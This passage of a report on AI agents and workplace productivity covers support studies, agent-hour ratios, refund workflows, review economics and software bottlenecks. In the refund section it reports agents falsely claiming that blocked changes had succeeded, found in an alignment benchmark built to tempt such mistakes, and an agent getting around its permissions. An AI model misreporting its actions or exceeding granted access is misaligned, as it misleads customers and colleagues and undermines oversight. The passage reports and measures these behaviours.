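Without the agent, the replies would take 1,000 minutes. The suspicious worker saves only a fifth of that time, mainly because they rewrite 50 correct replies. The trusting worker saves all of it but sends ten wrong replies. The careful worker spends about 41 minutes for each wrong reply prevented, which is little time if the reply promises a refund but a lot if it confirms a lunch booking.

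### Novices and experts with an earlier assistant

The same tool can also help some workers much more than others. As a comparison for the eleven teams, Verì cites an older and far larger study, *Generative AI at Work* by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025). It covers 5,172 customer-support workers at a software company, which introduced an AI assistant mainly in 2020 and 2021. During a chat, the assistant suggested replies that workers could send, edit or ignore. It took no actions itself, so it was not an agent, and its model was several generations older than today's.

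The company gave workers access to the assistant at different times, so the researchers could compare those who had just received it with those still waiting in the same months. The waiting workers provide an estimate of what would have happened without the assistant, as long as the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. This comparison is less reliable than choosing at random who got access first, but much better than comparing the same workers before and after they got it.

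With access to the assistant, workers resolved about 15% more issues per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled workers improved by around 30%, and the quality of their work also rose. Workers with two months' experience and the assistant performed about as well as those with more than six months' experience without it. The most experienced and skilled workers became only slightly faster, and the quality of their work fell a little.

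The likely explanation is that the assistant was trained on past conversations, including those of the best workers, so its suggestions could help newcomers adopt those workers' habits but offered the best workers little that was new. The small fall in quality is consistent with mild over-trust, in which experts accepted suggestions that were worse than what they would have written themselves.

The 15% gain is the effect of having access to the assistant, so it includes workers who ignored most of the suggestions. It also depends on how many novices the company employed. A support centre where most people have been in the job for ten years should expect a smaller gain from a similar assistant, even if everyone uses it.

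### Individuals and teams

A person's gain from AI also depends on what help they already have. *The Cybernetic Teammate*, published in *Organization Science* in June 2026, reports an experiment with 791 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. In a one-day online workshop in 2024, participants developed ideas for real product problems from their own business units. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without a chatbot based on GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side, which is how the company normally starts new products.

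Experts scored the quality of each proposal without knowing which group it came from. The table shows how much each group's average score differed from that of people who worked alone without AI, in standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores are spread).

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 0 (baseline) | 0.37 |
| Two-person team | 0.24 | 0.39 |

If the scores follow a bell curve, the gain of 0.37 standard deviations for individuals using AI moves their average proposal to about the 64th percentile of the baseline group. One person with AI did about as well as two people without it. Teams gained only about 0.15 standard deviations from AI, a difference that chance could easily have produced. Adding a colleague to a person who already had AI barely changed the average score.

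This may be partly because AI supplied some of what the colleague would have contributed. Without AI, the research staff leaned towards technical ideas and the commercial staff towards marketing ones. With AI, both groups produced more balanced proposals. AI improved people's ideas more than their ability to pick the best one, so human judgement still mattered for the choice.

The experiment gives managers some support for moving half of each team to other work at the stage of early ideas, but the work it studied ended with a proposal. In a real project, the commercial colleague may also get the sales department to accept the product six months later.

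The experiment removed most of the ordinary obstacles to adoption. The researchers gave the AI groups an hour of training, recommended prompts and a whole day for the task, and the participants had signed up for a programme to learn about generative AI. The results are therefore closer to the effect of using the tool than to the effect of offering it to a whole company.

In other settings, AI can make a team perform worse. *The Cybernetic Teammate* cites a laboratory study in which AI outperformed people at a task, but teams that included it did worse overall, with less trust and poorer coordination.

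### Many agents for each person

The customer-support workers and the Procter & Gamble staff each had one assistant, which did nothing until they typed something. An employee can now start several agents and leave them running at the same time. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) studied how this affects work at their own company. By August 2026, AI agents at Anthropic worked six hours for every hour that employees worked.

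*Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the study, explains how the researchers counted hours. Agent hours cover only the sessions that employees started themselves and any further agents those sessions launched, excluding waits of more than 30 minutes. Employee hours are the number of employees times 40 a week. A ratio of 6 to 1 therefore means 240 agent hours per employee per week, which is possible in a 168-hour week only because many agents run at the same time. In the research departments, the ratio was 19 to 1. The ratio measures activity rather than output, since an agent that spends three hours on the wrong approach still adds three hours to the total.

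Output rose as well. To estimate how much of the increase came from agents, Wilmers and colleagues compared 192 engineers who adopted them with 74 who did not. An engineer counted as an adopter from the first month with at least five agent sessions. The comparison adjusts for lasting differences between people and for changes that affected everyone in a given month. Engineers added much more code after adopting agents. But they chose when to start, as the researchers point out, and someone may well start using agents in the month when a big coding project begins, which would have raised their output anyway.

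As agents produced more, employees' attention became the bottleneck. The researchers estimated how long people would need to read everything their agents wrote in a week, at 250 words a minute. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026), a software engineer's commentary, lists the results: 12 hours in marketing and communications, 26 in legal and policy, 43 in finance and accounting, and 424 in engineering and research. An engineer who did nothing else for 40 hours could read about 9% of it. People in that department are clearly accepting most of their agents' output without reading it, or relying on tests and other agents to check it, though nobody needs to read every line.

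Agents spend more time waiting for human input than working, according to Hochstein. Park and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, put the waiting at 80% of session time, but the summary line of Quiroz-Gutierrez's article describes the 80% as a share of delays, so Hochstein's wording is safer.

Faster agents don't remove this limit. Suppose an agent works for 15 minutes and then needs three minutes of a person's attention. One person can keep six agents busy and deal with 20 results an hour. If a new model finishes the same work in six minutes, the person can keep only three agents busy and still deals with 20 results an hour. The person can get more done only if each result needs less attention or is worth more.

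Some Anthropic staff try to reduce the attention that agents need, for example by building an agent that sorts other agents' requests. One engineer complained that agents ask for help with trivial problems as urgently as with serious ones. Such "meta-work" rose from 10% to 22% of employees' interactive sessions, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. An automatic classifier estimated these percentages from one-line summaries of chats, and they don't measure the share of the working day spent on meta-work.

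Hochstein notes that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An idle agent costs far less than an idle employee. Waiting agents are a problem only if their next task is worth more than whatever the person is doing instead.

Anthropic is also studying its own product. Its employees get new models early and know them unusually well, and one told the researchers that employees feel constant pressure to use Claude for everything. The company roughly tripled in size within a year, which by itself changes how people work. It published only summary figures, so outsiders can't repeat the analysis. Wilmers and colleagues suggest that Anthropic could be a leading indicator for the wider economy. That seems plausible for what happens once people run many agents at once, but the study is little help in predicting how many people elsewhere will do so.

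Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on interviews at 58 businesses that use Claude. Interviewees said the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around AI. These are customers' own accounts, and they don't include companies that stopped using Claude. If the accounts are right, much of the value depends on changes that individual employees can't make, however willing they are to use the agent.

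## Connecting an agent to systems, permissions and review rules

An employee can give an agent a refund request, but usually can't give it a login to the payment system or the authority to spend the company's money. The people who run the company's systems and write its rules make those decisions. A model that handles refunds perfectly in a test can't issue any at the company until they agree, and the conditions they set affect how much staff time it can save.

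### One refund request

Suppose a customer tells an online shop that a coffee machine arrived broken and asks for a $180 refund. *trajectory-judge* (2026), a paper on grading agents, lists what an agent must do to handle this request. The agent must verify who the customer is, look up the order, read the refund policy for the item and confirm that the customer is eligible. It must then refund exactly the authorised amount, or pass the case to a person if the customer isn't eligible. Its reply may state only what the records support.

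A company's systems may hold conflicting records. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 current models in simulated versions of ten business systems, including Zendesk for support tickets and Slack for staff chat. In one task, Zendesk listed a ticket as solved, while Slack messages said that someone had reopened it. Sixteen models reported the ticket as open, in 47 of 57 runs. The researchers had planted the messages and counted these reports as errors. In a real company, the chat might be more up to date than the ticket. An experienced employee would know which to believe, but an agent would need written guidance.

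The agent also needs an account in each system. With too little access it can read the order but not refund it, and with too much it can see other customers' data. One team interviewed for *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) gave its agent the same permissions as the employee using it, but the agent could still get around them where the permissions on tools and documents conflicted.

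The refund itself may go through an old program that staff operate by clicking through screens. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that operates one company's support software through its screens. Hand-written code turns each screen into structured text for the model. A new button can break that code, so the team checks every day for unrecognised elements.

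The agent also needs information about the company's procedure. Borovkov and colleagues tested how well models could predict what support staff had done next in past cases. The best general model predicted the right type of action 48% of the time, while a small model trained on the company's own records did so 79% of the time. The general models date from 2025 and newer ones may do better, but they still can't learn an unpublished procedure from public text.

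One step can also succeed while the next fails, as *AI Agent Systems* (2026) warns. If an agent issues a refund but fails to record it on the ticket, the next person who opens the ticket may refund the customer again.

Suppose the shop also requires its finance department to approve refunds above $150. The agent finishes its part in two minutes on Friday evening, but the customer waits until Monday for approval. In one of Sadon and colleagues' tasks, an employee tells the agent that Finance approved a refund by phone that morning, but nobody has recorded the approval. The correct response is to withhold confirmation. This protects the company if the claim is false but delays the refund if it is true.

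A customer who isn't eligible but threatens to sue should go to a person. This works only if somebody reads the queue where the agent sends such cases. The agent also has to pass on what it has found, because otherwise the employee has to start again and the agent has saved no work.

If a customer complains a month after an agent handled their request, the shop needs a record of what happened, and the agent's own account may be wrong. In most of Sadon and colleagues' tasks, the software blocked every change and returned a refusal to the model. In 290 of the 2,304 runs that produced an answer, the model made a false claim about an action or a record, typically telling a customer or colleague that the refused change had gone through. The researchers could detect these false claims because separate software logged everything the agent attempted.

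Forty percent of these runs contained a violation, but the researchers designed the tasks to tempt agents into mistakes, so this isn't an estimate of the error rate in ordinary work. The test also runs on a commercial product that its makers have an interest in promoting. The differences between models are more useful to a buyer. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each had violations in 22% of their runs overall, but on refunds and orders Opus 5.5 had them in 12 of 18 runs and Astra had none. A benchmark with realistic systems can therefore reveal many of the ways a refund can go wrong.

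### Infrastructure and upkeep

Lorica (2026), in *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments*, found that getting agents into use at banks, utilities, manufacturers and retailers often depended on cleaning up data, documenting processes and improving internal software. Many of these companies had done this work well before the current AI boom. A company that hasn't done it will spend more to deploy the same agent. Lorica warns that most of the published results come from vendors or the companies themselves.

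*Making Sense of AI Agents Hype* (Su, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) analysed 138 conference talks given by practitioners between September 2024 and September 2025. Speakers described trouble connecting tools, frameworks and memory, and several projects failed because they didn't fit a business need. People usually give talks about projects that worked, so failures are probably more common in practice than in these talks.

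Two agents with similar test results can place very different demands on a company's computers. Salman and colleagues compared two open-source systems, OpenClaw and NanoBot, on 100 prompts. OpenClaw fully completed 31% and NanoBot 25%. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 3 points in NanoBot's favour to 15 in OpenClaw's, so the test doesn't establish that either is better. The researchers also measured resource use on 23 of the prompts, of which each system completed six. OpenClaw took about three times as long as NanoBot, and its peak memory use was about nineteen times as high.

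OpenClaw had a median run time of 34 seconds and a median peak memory of about 2,927 megabytes, compared with 10 seconds and about 136 megabytes for NanoBot. At those peaks, a server with 64 gigabytes of memory could run about 22 copies of OpenClaw at once, or about 480 of NanoBot. This difference in capacity matters to a company that wants to handle hundreds of requests at once, but hardly matters to one that handles five.

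The comparison has serious limits. Both systems used an old model, GPT-4o mini, and attempted each prompt only once. The single scorer knew which system had produced each result. The systems' settings and tools also differed, so the harness alone may not explain the extra time and memory. Some prompts needed credentials, prepared files or a logged-in session, and the records don't show whether both systems had them. Some failures may therefore be due to missing access rather than lack of ability. A company whose pilot fails should check for the same problem.

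An extra 24 seconds would disrupt a phone call but make no difference to refunds processed overnight. In Pan and colleagues' survey, 66% of deployed agents could take minutes or longer to respond, and only 5 of the 20 organisations they studied in depth needed answers in real time.

Running a model is often cheap compared with paying staff. Sadon and colleagues spent $57 on 123 runs of Claude Opus 5.5, or 46 cents each, about the cost of a minute of work at $30 an hour. Claude Fable 5.1 cost $1.32 a run. These figures exclude the cost of building and maintaining the connections to other systems. Maintenance continues even when the model improves, because a new model can break an agent built around the old one. For this reason, some of the teams Pan and colleagues interviewed run old models alongside new ones.

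*Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* (2026) gives a formula for the hours an agent must save per case to cover its costs:

h* = (C/N + c) / r

Here C is the fixed cost, N the number of cases, c the non-labour cost per case, and r the cost of an hour of staff time. Hours saved are counted after subtracting the time staff spend on checking, rework and exceptions. With a fixed cost of $100,000, $100 per case and staff at $150 an hour, the agent must save 67 hours per case for 10 cases, or 14 hours per case for 50.

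The same formula applies to refunds, assuming the same fixed cost, 50 cents per refund and staff at $30 an hour. To break even, a shop with 50,000 refunds needs to save 5 minutes on each. A shop with 10,000 needs to save 21 minutes, which is impossible if a refund takes 12 minutes by hand. Large fixed costs therefore favour a few high-volume uses. That fits what Adobe, Salesforce and other early adopters said in *Agentic AI early adopters have failed, pivoted, and learned these 3 lessons* (Lazzaro, 2026), which is that agents pay off with fewer, more targeted deployments.

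### Limits, approvals and responsibility

Before an agent can use customer records, security and legal staff will want to know where the data goes. In Pan and colleagues' survey, 69% of deployed agents retrieved confidential or sensitive data. One healthcare team relied on contracts that forbid the model's provider from training on the team's data. Other companies keep the data on their own machines, which often means using a smaller, less capable model, so they can't expect it to match a larger model's benchmark results.

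*Agentic AI in Industry* (Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 practitioners at 12 companies about AI in software development. Difficulty connecting agents to systems, permissions and review rules was one of four recurring barriers. The others were scattered information, weak performance on a company's own code and terminology, and output that varies from one run to the next. Seven companies used AI mainly as an assistant, four gave agents limited tasks such as reviewing code, and one used several agents together in its regular work. Four of the 12 companies had tried more advanced uses in experiments than they had adopted in regular work.

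One company in a safety-regulated field built a group of agents to assess the risks of malfunctions. Safety rules required the company to document the tool's weaknesses and the limits of its behaviour, which it couldn't do for a system whose output varies. At another company, code-review agents reportedly cut the time to fix bugs from days or weeks to hours, but people still had to verify the results.

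The researchers recruited through professional networks and favoured people who knew about AI. Seven of the companies were large, and four of those had one participant each. How common each level of use is can't be estimated from this sample. The findings about barriers are more credible because earlier studies had found the same barriers.

Pan and colleagues studied a wider range of industries. Between April and November 2025 they interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners, 86 of whom described agents in full or pilot use. Of these agents, 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. Six of the interviewed teams let their agents read data but not change it. Teams accepted these limits to make their agents more reliable. The percentages give a rough picture of leading adopters in 2025, because the survey drew heavily on the researchers' own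 networks and respondents could skip questions (60 answered the one about steps). Models have also improved greatly since then.

Organisations don't automatically give more capable models more freedom. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports on two surveys by the trade publication VentureBeat of organisations with autonomous agents. The share that allowed agents to make some changes to live systems without human review, or planned to within a year, was 75% in July 2026 and 56% in August. A drop this large in one month may partly reflect different respondents.

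Companies also face pressure to check less. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that automation is getting cheaper faster than human checking, which tempts companies to use output that nobody has verified. Who answers for mistakes probably affects whether a company requires review. A manager who would be blamed for a wrong refund may gain little from the minutes saved, and so has good reason to insist on human approval. At the US utility Duke Energy, according to Lorica, agents coordinate the simulations for planning the electricity grid, but engineers review the results and make the decisions.

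### The cost and value of checking

A rule that a person must check every result limits what even a perfect agent can save. Suppose a refund takes 12 minutes by hand and checking the agent's version takes 3. If the agent is wrong, the employee does the refund again from the start. With an error rate of q, and ignoring the agent's own running time, the saving per refund is

12 − 3 − 12q minutes

If the agent makes no errors, the saving is 9 minutes, or 75%. It falls to 65% if the agent gets 10% of refunds wrong, and to 50% if it gets 25% wrong. Quicker checking can raise the saving above 75%, which a better model cannot do.

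Patwardhan and colleagues make the same kind of calculation for GDPval, adding the model's time, an expert's review time and the expected time to redo failed work. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, finds that review time alone limits the speed-up from GPT-5 on these tasks to 3.6 times. GDPval's own estimate, which also includes the time experts spend redoing failed work, is between 1.12 and 1.39 times. OpenAI's announcement of GDPval had described leading models as roughly 100 times faster than experts. Less of the work from newer models needs redoing, but the limit of 3.6 remains until experts can check the work faster or safely leave some of it unchecked.

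So far the calculation treats review only as a cost. A missed error also costs time, for example when someone has to recover money from the wrong customer. Suppose reviewers catch 80% of errors and each one they miss takes c minutes to put right. The expected time per refund is then

- with every refund checked: 3 + q × (0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × c)
- with none checked: q × c

The table compares both with 12 minutes by hand, assuming that staff make no errors. Any staff errors would improve the agent's relative results in both columns.

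| Agent's error rate | Time to put right a missed error | Saving if staff check everything | Saving if staff check nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 hour | 6.8 minutes | 6.0 minutes |
| 1% | 1 hour | 8.8 minutes | 11.4 minutes |
| 10% | 10 hours | −4.0 minutes | −48.0 minutes |
| 1% | 10 hours | 7.7 minutes | 6.0 minutes |
| 0.1% | 10 hours | 8.9 minutes | 11.4 minutes |

With a 1% error rate, the review rule adds 2.6 minutes per refund if a missed error wastes one hour, but saves 1.7 minutes if it wastes ten. With a 10% error rate and ten hours wasted per missed error, checking prevents most of the loss, but the errors that reviewers miss still waste more time than the agent saves. In this example, checking saves time overall if the error rate is above 7.8% when a missed error wastes one hour, or above 0.64% when it wastes ten.

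These thresholds depend on how many errors reviewers catch. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) accounts for this with a formula that attributes to automation only the share of missed fraud that a reviewer would have caught. If the shop's reviewers caught 20% of errors instead of 80%, the error rate would have to be four times as high for checking to be worthwhile.

Reviewers may also become less careful when they trust the agent. Lijo tested this with an AI reviewer that checked briefs containing nine figures each. When told that the drafts had a tenth of their actual error rate, it checked seven fewer figures per brief than when given the true rate, and it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none. The experiment involved no human reviewers, but an employee who has just approved 200 correct refunds may well read the next one less carefully.

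An organisation can reduce review work by checking only the doubtful cases, if the agent indicates which those are. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) estimated how much output people would have to check in document work for regulated financial firms. They had to check everything when the AI didn't state its confidence. When it did, and also cited its sources, checking 49% was enough to keep the remaining errors within 1% in 17 of 20 set-ups. In the refund example, checking 49% of cases would raise the maximum saving from 75% to about 88%. Ahuja is an independent researcher working alone. Most of the documents were synthetic and cleaner than real ones, so a real firm would probably have to check more.

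Borovkov and colleagues measured how much staff time an approval rule added in live customer support. For a week, they compared two versions of their agent, with about 17,000 customers in each group. In one version, staff had to confirm the final step of every case. In the other, the agent could finish a case alone when its confidence was high enough. Staff time per customer fell from 188 to 150 seconds, or 20% (the paper gives 25%), and the quality of the resolutions did not change significantly. The agent still passed uncertain cases to staff, and the company restricted it to low-risk actions, so the result doesn't support removing approval from large refunds.

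In a separate test, the version that could finish cases alone cut staff time per customer by 39% compared with staff working without the agent, from 227 to 139 seconds. It completed 45% of sessions without help. Staff spent some of the remaining review time on personal preferences or optional steps, which accounted for 37% of the suggestions they rejected during an earlier stage.

In Pan and colleagues' survey, 80% of the deployed agents were meant to increase productivity, but only 39% of respondents had compared their agents with existing software or with people doing the work. Another 26% said that no meaningful baseline existed, sometimes because the old process combined several programs with human steps.

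In 15 of the 20 interview cases, the team had no benchmark of its own and relied on user feedback, monitoring or A/B tests, which give different versions to different users. A well-run A/B test against the old process can estimate what would have happened without the agent, which user feedback alone can't do. In some work, feedback also comes late. For example, a team that automates insurance approvals learns of some errors only through financial losses or delays for patients.

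## From faster tasks to finished work

A customer still has to wait for the finance department to approve a large refund, however quickly an agent prepares it. Most work in an organisation passes through several stages, and a bottleneck is the stage that limits the output of the whole process. The best evidence on bottlenecks comes from software development, where programmers' tools record almost every stage between the first line of code and the finished product.

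### The arithmetic of a bottleneck

Suppose a software team takes ten days to deliver a change. Writing the code takes four days and review by a colleague takes two. Testing, release and deciding what to build take the other four. An agent that halves the coding time saves two days, so the total falls by 20%.

Computer scientists call the general rule Amdahl's law, and use it to work out how much faster a program runs when only part of it speeds up:

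new time ÷ old time = (1 − s) + s/β

This is the reciprocal of Cunningham's formula for fixed proportions, where s is the share of the total time that the stage took before it got faster, and β is how many times faster it has become. With s at 0.4 and β at 2, the result is 0.8. If the agent wrote the code instantly, the result would be 0.6, so no coding agent could reduce this team's delivery time below six days while the other stages stay the same.

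The other stages may not stay the same. If the agent's code is longer or harder to follow, review might take three days instead of two. The change would then take nine days, only 10% less than before. If review took four days, there would be no overall time saving.

A bottleneck also limits how many changes the team finishes. Suppose the team can write 10 changes a week and review 12. With an agent it writes 20 but still reviews only 12, so finished work rises by 20% and the review queue grows by eight changes a week. After ten weeks, 80 changes are waiting, which is nearly seven weeks of reviewing, so a new change takes far longer to reach users than it did without the agent. Pass-through is the share of a gain at one stage that reaches the next. Here it is 20%, because coding output rose by 100% and finished work by 20%. The team could raise it by moving people from writing to reviewing.

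### Coding and finished work at 718 companies

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, measured pass-through using data on about 300 million work events at 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026. The events include code changes, progress on assigned tasks and calendar meetings. The data come from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking the work of engineering teams.

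Three of the measures count code: lines of code, commits and pull requests. Lines of code are the simplest. A commit is a saved set of changes, and a pull request is a larger set that a programmer submits for review. Two others, issues and epics, count finished work. An issue is a task in a tracking system such as Jira, and it counts as resolved once the code is in use. An epic is a whole project or feature.

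Because the firms started using AI at different times, Chen and Stratton could compare the change at firms that had adopted it with the change at firms that adopted later or not at all. After firms adopted agents, lines of code rose by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%. The effects on issues and epics were positive but small, and not statistically significant, so chance could easily have produced them. The estimates rule out a gain in output of more than 12%. Earlier coding assistants, which suggest code as a programmer types, had smaller effects of 12%, 9% and 5% respectively on lines of code, commits and pull requests, and only the effect on commits was significant.

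A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that the effect is zero. If the true gain in resolved issues were 8%, it would be about a third as large as the 23% gain in pull requests. At the upper limit of 12%, it would be about half as large.

Chen and Stratton trace the loss to code review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and involved more comments, and a larger share of code changes needed revision. As with the ten-day team, the agent speeds up one stage and adds work to the next.

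Their comparison, like the one in the customer-support study, assumes that without AI the early adopters would have followed the same path as the other firms. Chen and Stratton defend this assumption by pointing to how companies buy software. A company gathers information, gets security and legal approval, and runs a small pilot. The time this takes varies a lot between firms, for reasons that plausibly have little to do with how fast they are growing. The assumption could still fail if firms that expected a busy year hurried the purchase through, because their output would have risen anyway. But a busy year should raise resolved issues as well as code, so this would not easily explain why code rose so much more than resolved issues did.

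Resolved issues are a better measure of output than lines of code, because they exclude code that nobody puts into use. Counting them could miss a gain if agents led teams to take on bigger issues. Chen and Stratton checked this by training a model to predict how long an engineer would need for each issue, and found no change in the average predicted time. The count can also miss small fixes, because an engineer who gets an agent to fix a fault in ten minutes may never create an issue for it. A team also can't resolve more issues than people create, so slow planning would hold the count down. And a new feature counts the same however much customers value it.

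Firms could also have produced the same output with fewer people. Chen and Stratton found no significant effect on employment, and for agents they ruled out a fall of more than 2.9% in a firm's total workforce. The estimate for engineers is much less precise and allows for a fall of up to 13.8%. A firm that resolved the same number of issues with 13.8% fewer engineers would have raised its output per engineer by 16%, so there could still be a productivity gain that the issue count alone would not show.

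### From code to releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed individual programmers instead of firms. They studied more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, and relied partly on Microsoft's internal usage records to identify who had adopted AI tools. They estimated effects for three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone until a task is done. The table shows the combined effect of all three on each stage of the work.

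| Stage | Output compared with before adoption |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180%, while releases, the packaged versions that users install, rose by 30%. Most of the shrinkage in the increase occurs at the first step, between lines of code and files, so lines of code are a particularly bad guide to what a team will deliver.

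To explain the pattern, Demirer and colleagues model each stage as a combination of what the previous stage produced and further effort, such as reviewing or deciding what to release. If the previous stage's output grows by a factor A and that further effort stays fixed, the next stage grows by a factor of

[θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The weight θ is how strongly a stage's output depends on the work coming in from the stage before. The elasticity of substitution, σ, is how easily more incoming work can make up for a shortage of human effort. When σ is zero, it can't make up for any of the shortage, and whichever of the two is scarcer limits output. The developers' results fit a σ of 0.25, which is close to zero.

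With σ at 0.25 and θ at one half (an assumed value), doubling the code raises output at the next stage by 21% and at the stage after that by 9%. Ten times as much code raises output at the next stage by 26%, and an unlimited supply adds almost nothing more. The model also implies that a tool that helps at a late stage can increase releases more than one with a much larger effect on coding, because its gain passes through fewer stages. People who save time on coding can spend more time on review, which would let more of the gain through, but the model leaves out this important response.

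Choosing a comparison group was difficult because developers can use AI without leaving any public trace. Demirer and colleagues therefore matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from exactly one year earlier, when fewer people had AI tools. But anything else that changed between the two years can look like an effect of AI. It is reassuring that adopters and their matches followed similar trends before adoption, and that the same method found very small effects for two coding tools that don't use AI.

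The fall from 180% to 30% is less certain than either number alone, because they describe different groups of developers. The method measures each person's change relative to their own earlier average, so the release estimate can include only the few developers who had made a release in the weeks before adoption. Among adopters of GitHub's autonomous agent, it covers about one in eight of the developers in the commit estimate. The study also leaves out private repositories, where most companies keep their code.

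Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. Releases of new apps had increased by varying amounts since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of the four. A growing share of new apps failed to attract even a modest audience. The extra apps may be worse, or users may need more time to find them, and the data don't show which. The researchers expect better AI to ease the human bottlenecks, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*, but faster review won't help much if users' attention is the limit.

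### A company that ordered a doubling

In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity within a year by using AI. The company measured productivity by the number of pull requests each engineer had merged into the product's code per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the records of 802 of its developers. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, so the company reached its target in the tenth month.

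The order itself had little immediate effect. A developer's pull requests rose by about 12% when that person started using AI, then kept growing with use. The preferred estimate, based on comparing each developer with colleagues in the same months, is that AI had caused a 46% increase by April 2026. The rest of the doubling may have had other causes, or may be an effect of AI that this method can't separate from company-wide changes.

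Even the 46% is uncertain, because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them, and productive people may simply use them more. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with developers who had not yet started, put the average effect of adoption at 14% and 18%. Neither estimate is significant at the usual 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows over time.

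The increase in pull requests doesn't seem to come from cutting the same work into smaller pieces, which is one way to meet a target. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and new features and bug fixes grew faster than routine maintenance. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the increase. But longer code isn't necessarily more useful, and He and colleagues had no records of resolved issues or releases, so they couldn't measure how much the added work accomplished.

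The company kept up with the extra code largely by changing its review process. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that got an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which human reviewers left a comment fell from 39% to 21%.

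Pull requests that received a written human review were still slow. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of them took at least 63 hours from first commit to completion. That threshold peaked at 114 hours and was still 73 hours in 2026. The company had let more work bypass the review bottleneck, as an office might by raising the amount that staff can spend without approval.

Quality did not visibly suffer. Reverts are changes that undo earlier ones, usually because something went wrong. They fell slightly as a share of pull requests, although the number per developer rose. This is good evidence against a sudden large increase in broken code. Because developers only revert problems they have noticed, it is weaker evidence about faults that take a year to appear or code that the next programmer can't understand.

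### Comparing the three studies

| | Chen and Stratton | Demirer and colleagues | He and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studied | 718 firms | Over 100,000 GitHub developers | 802 developers at one firm |
| Pull requests | +23% | +150% | +109% in total, +46% attributed to AI |
| Finished work | No significant gain in issues, at most 12% | +30% in releases | Not measured |

The studies counted different kinds of output, so their results can differ without contradicting each other. Pull requests can double at one firm while resolved issues barely move at others. At Chen and Stratton's firms, at most about half of a coding gain became finished work. If the same limit applied to He and colleagues' 46% gain, finished work would rise by at most about 24%. Releases are a different measure again, because a release can contain one bug fix or fifty.

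That doesn't explain why the results for pull requests alone range from 23% to 150%. One reason is that Chen and Stratton measured the effect of a firm adopting agents. Like the effect of an offer, this is smaller than the effect on users. If half of a firm's engineers produce 46% more pull requests and the other half, starting from the same level, don't change, the firm's total rises by 23%, though the exact match with Chen and Stratton's figure is a coincidence.

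Demirer and colleagues' results are higher partly because they average each developer's percentage change, so a hobbyist counts as much as a full-time professional. If one developer goes from 2 commits a week to 4 and another from 50 to 55, their average gain is 55%, but their combined output rises by only 13%. Less active developers did gain more in the study, so its averages describe a typical user better than they describe total output. A company forecasting its output should expect less than the 150%.

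The firm that He and colleagues studied also had unusually good conditions, with no spending limits on AI tools and many new projects. They describe their estimates as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average. The firm had also automated much of its reviewing, and their 46% figure includes the effect of this. None of the three studies can show how much each of these differences contributes to the range.

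When a supplier or a team reports a gain, a manager should ask which stage of the work it comes from and look for the same gain at the last stage the company can measure. If pull requests rise, the manager should check whether resolved issues rise too, and if they do, whether customers use the results.

### Work that lands on colleagues

Work also shifts from one person to another in this way outside software. Some people Anthropic interviewed for *Working with AI* described colleagues who sent long AI-written texts for others to decipher. According to Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), a Chinese account of the study, such a text is known as a "Claude grenade". One example was seven pages of instructions sent to an IT team. An employee at one company said in a group chat that they would not read colleagues' AI emails.

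If an agent saves a manager 20 minutes by writing a long memo, and three colleagues each need ten extra minutes to understand it, the company loses ten minutes overall. A survey that asks each person how much time AI saves them would probably count the manager's 20 minutes and miss the 30 minutes lost, because the colleagues may not think of reading a memo as using AI.

Building a tool can create work later. Huxiu describes a quality inspector at a chemical plant who built a program to monitor filtration rates despite having no programming experience. Someone else will have to maintain it when the inspector leaves. The operations director of a large law firm considered building a recruitment dashboard in the same way, but dropped the idea after working out what it would involve.

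### Redesigning the work

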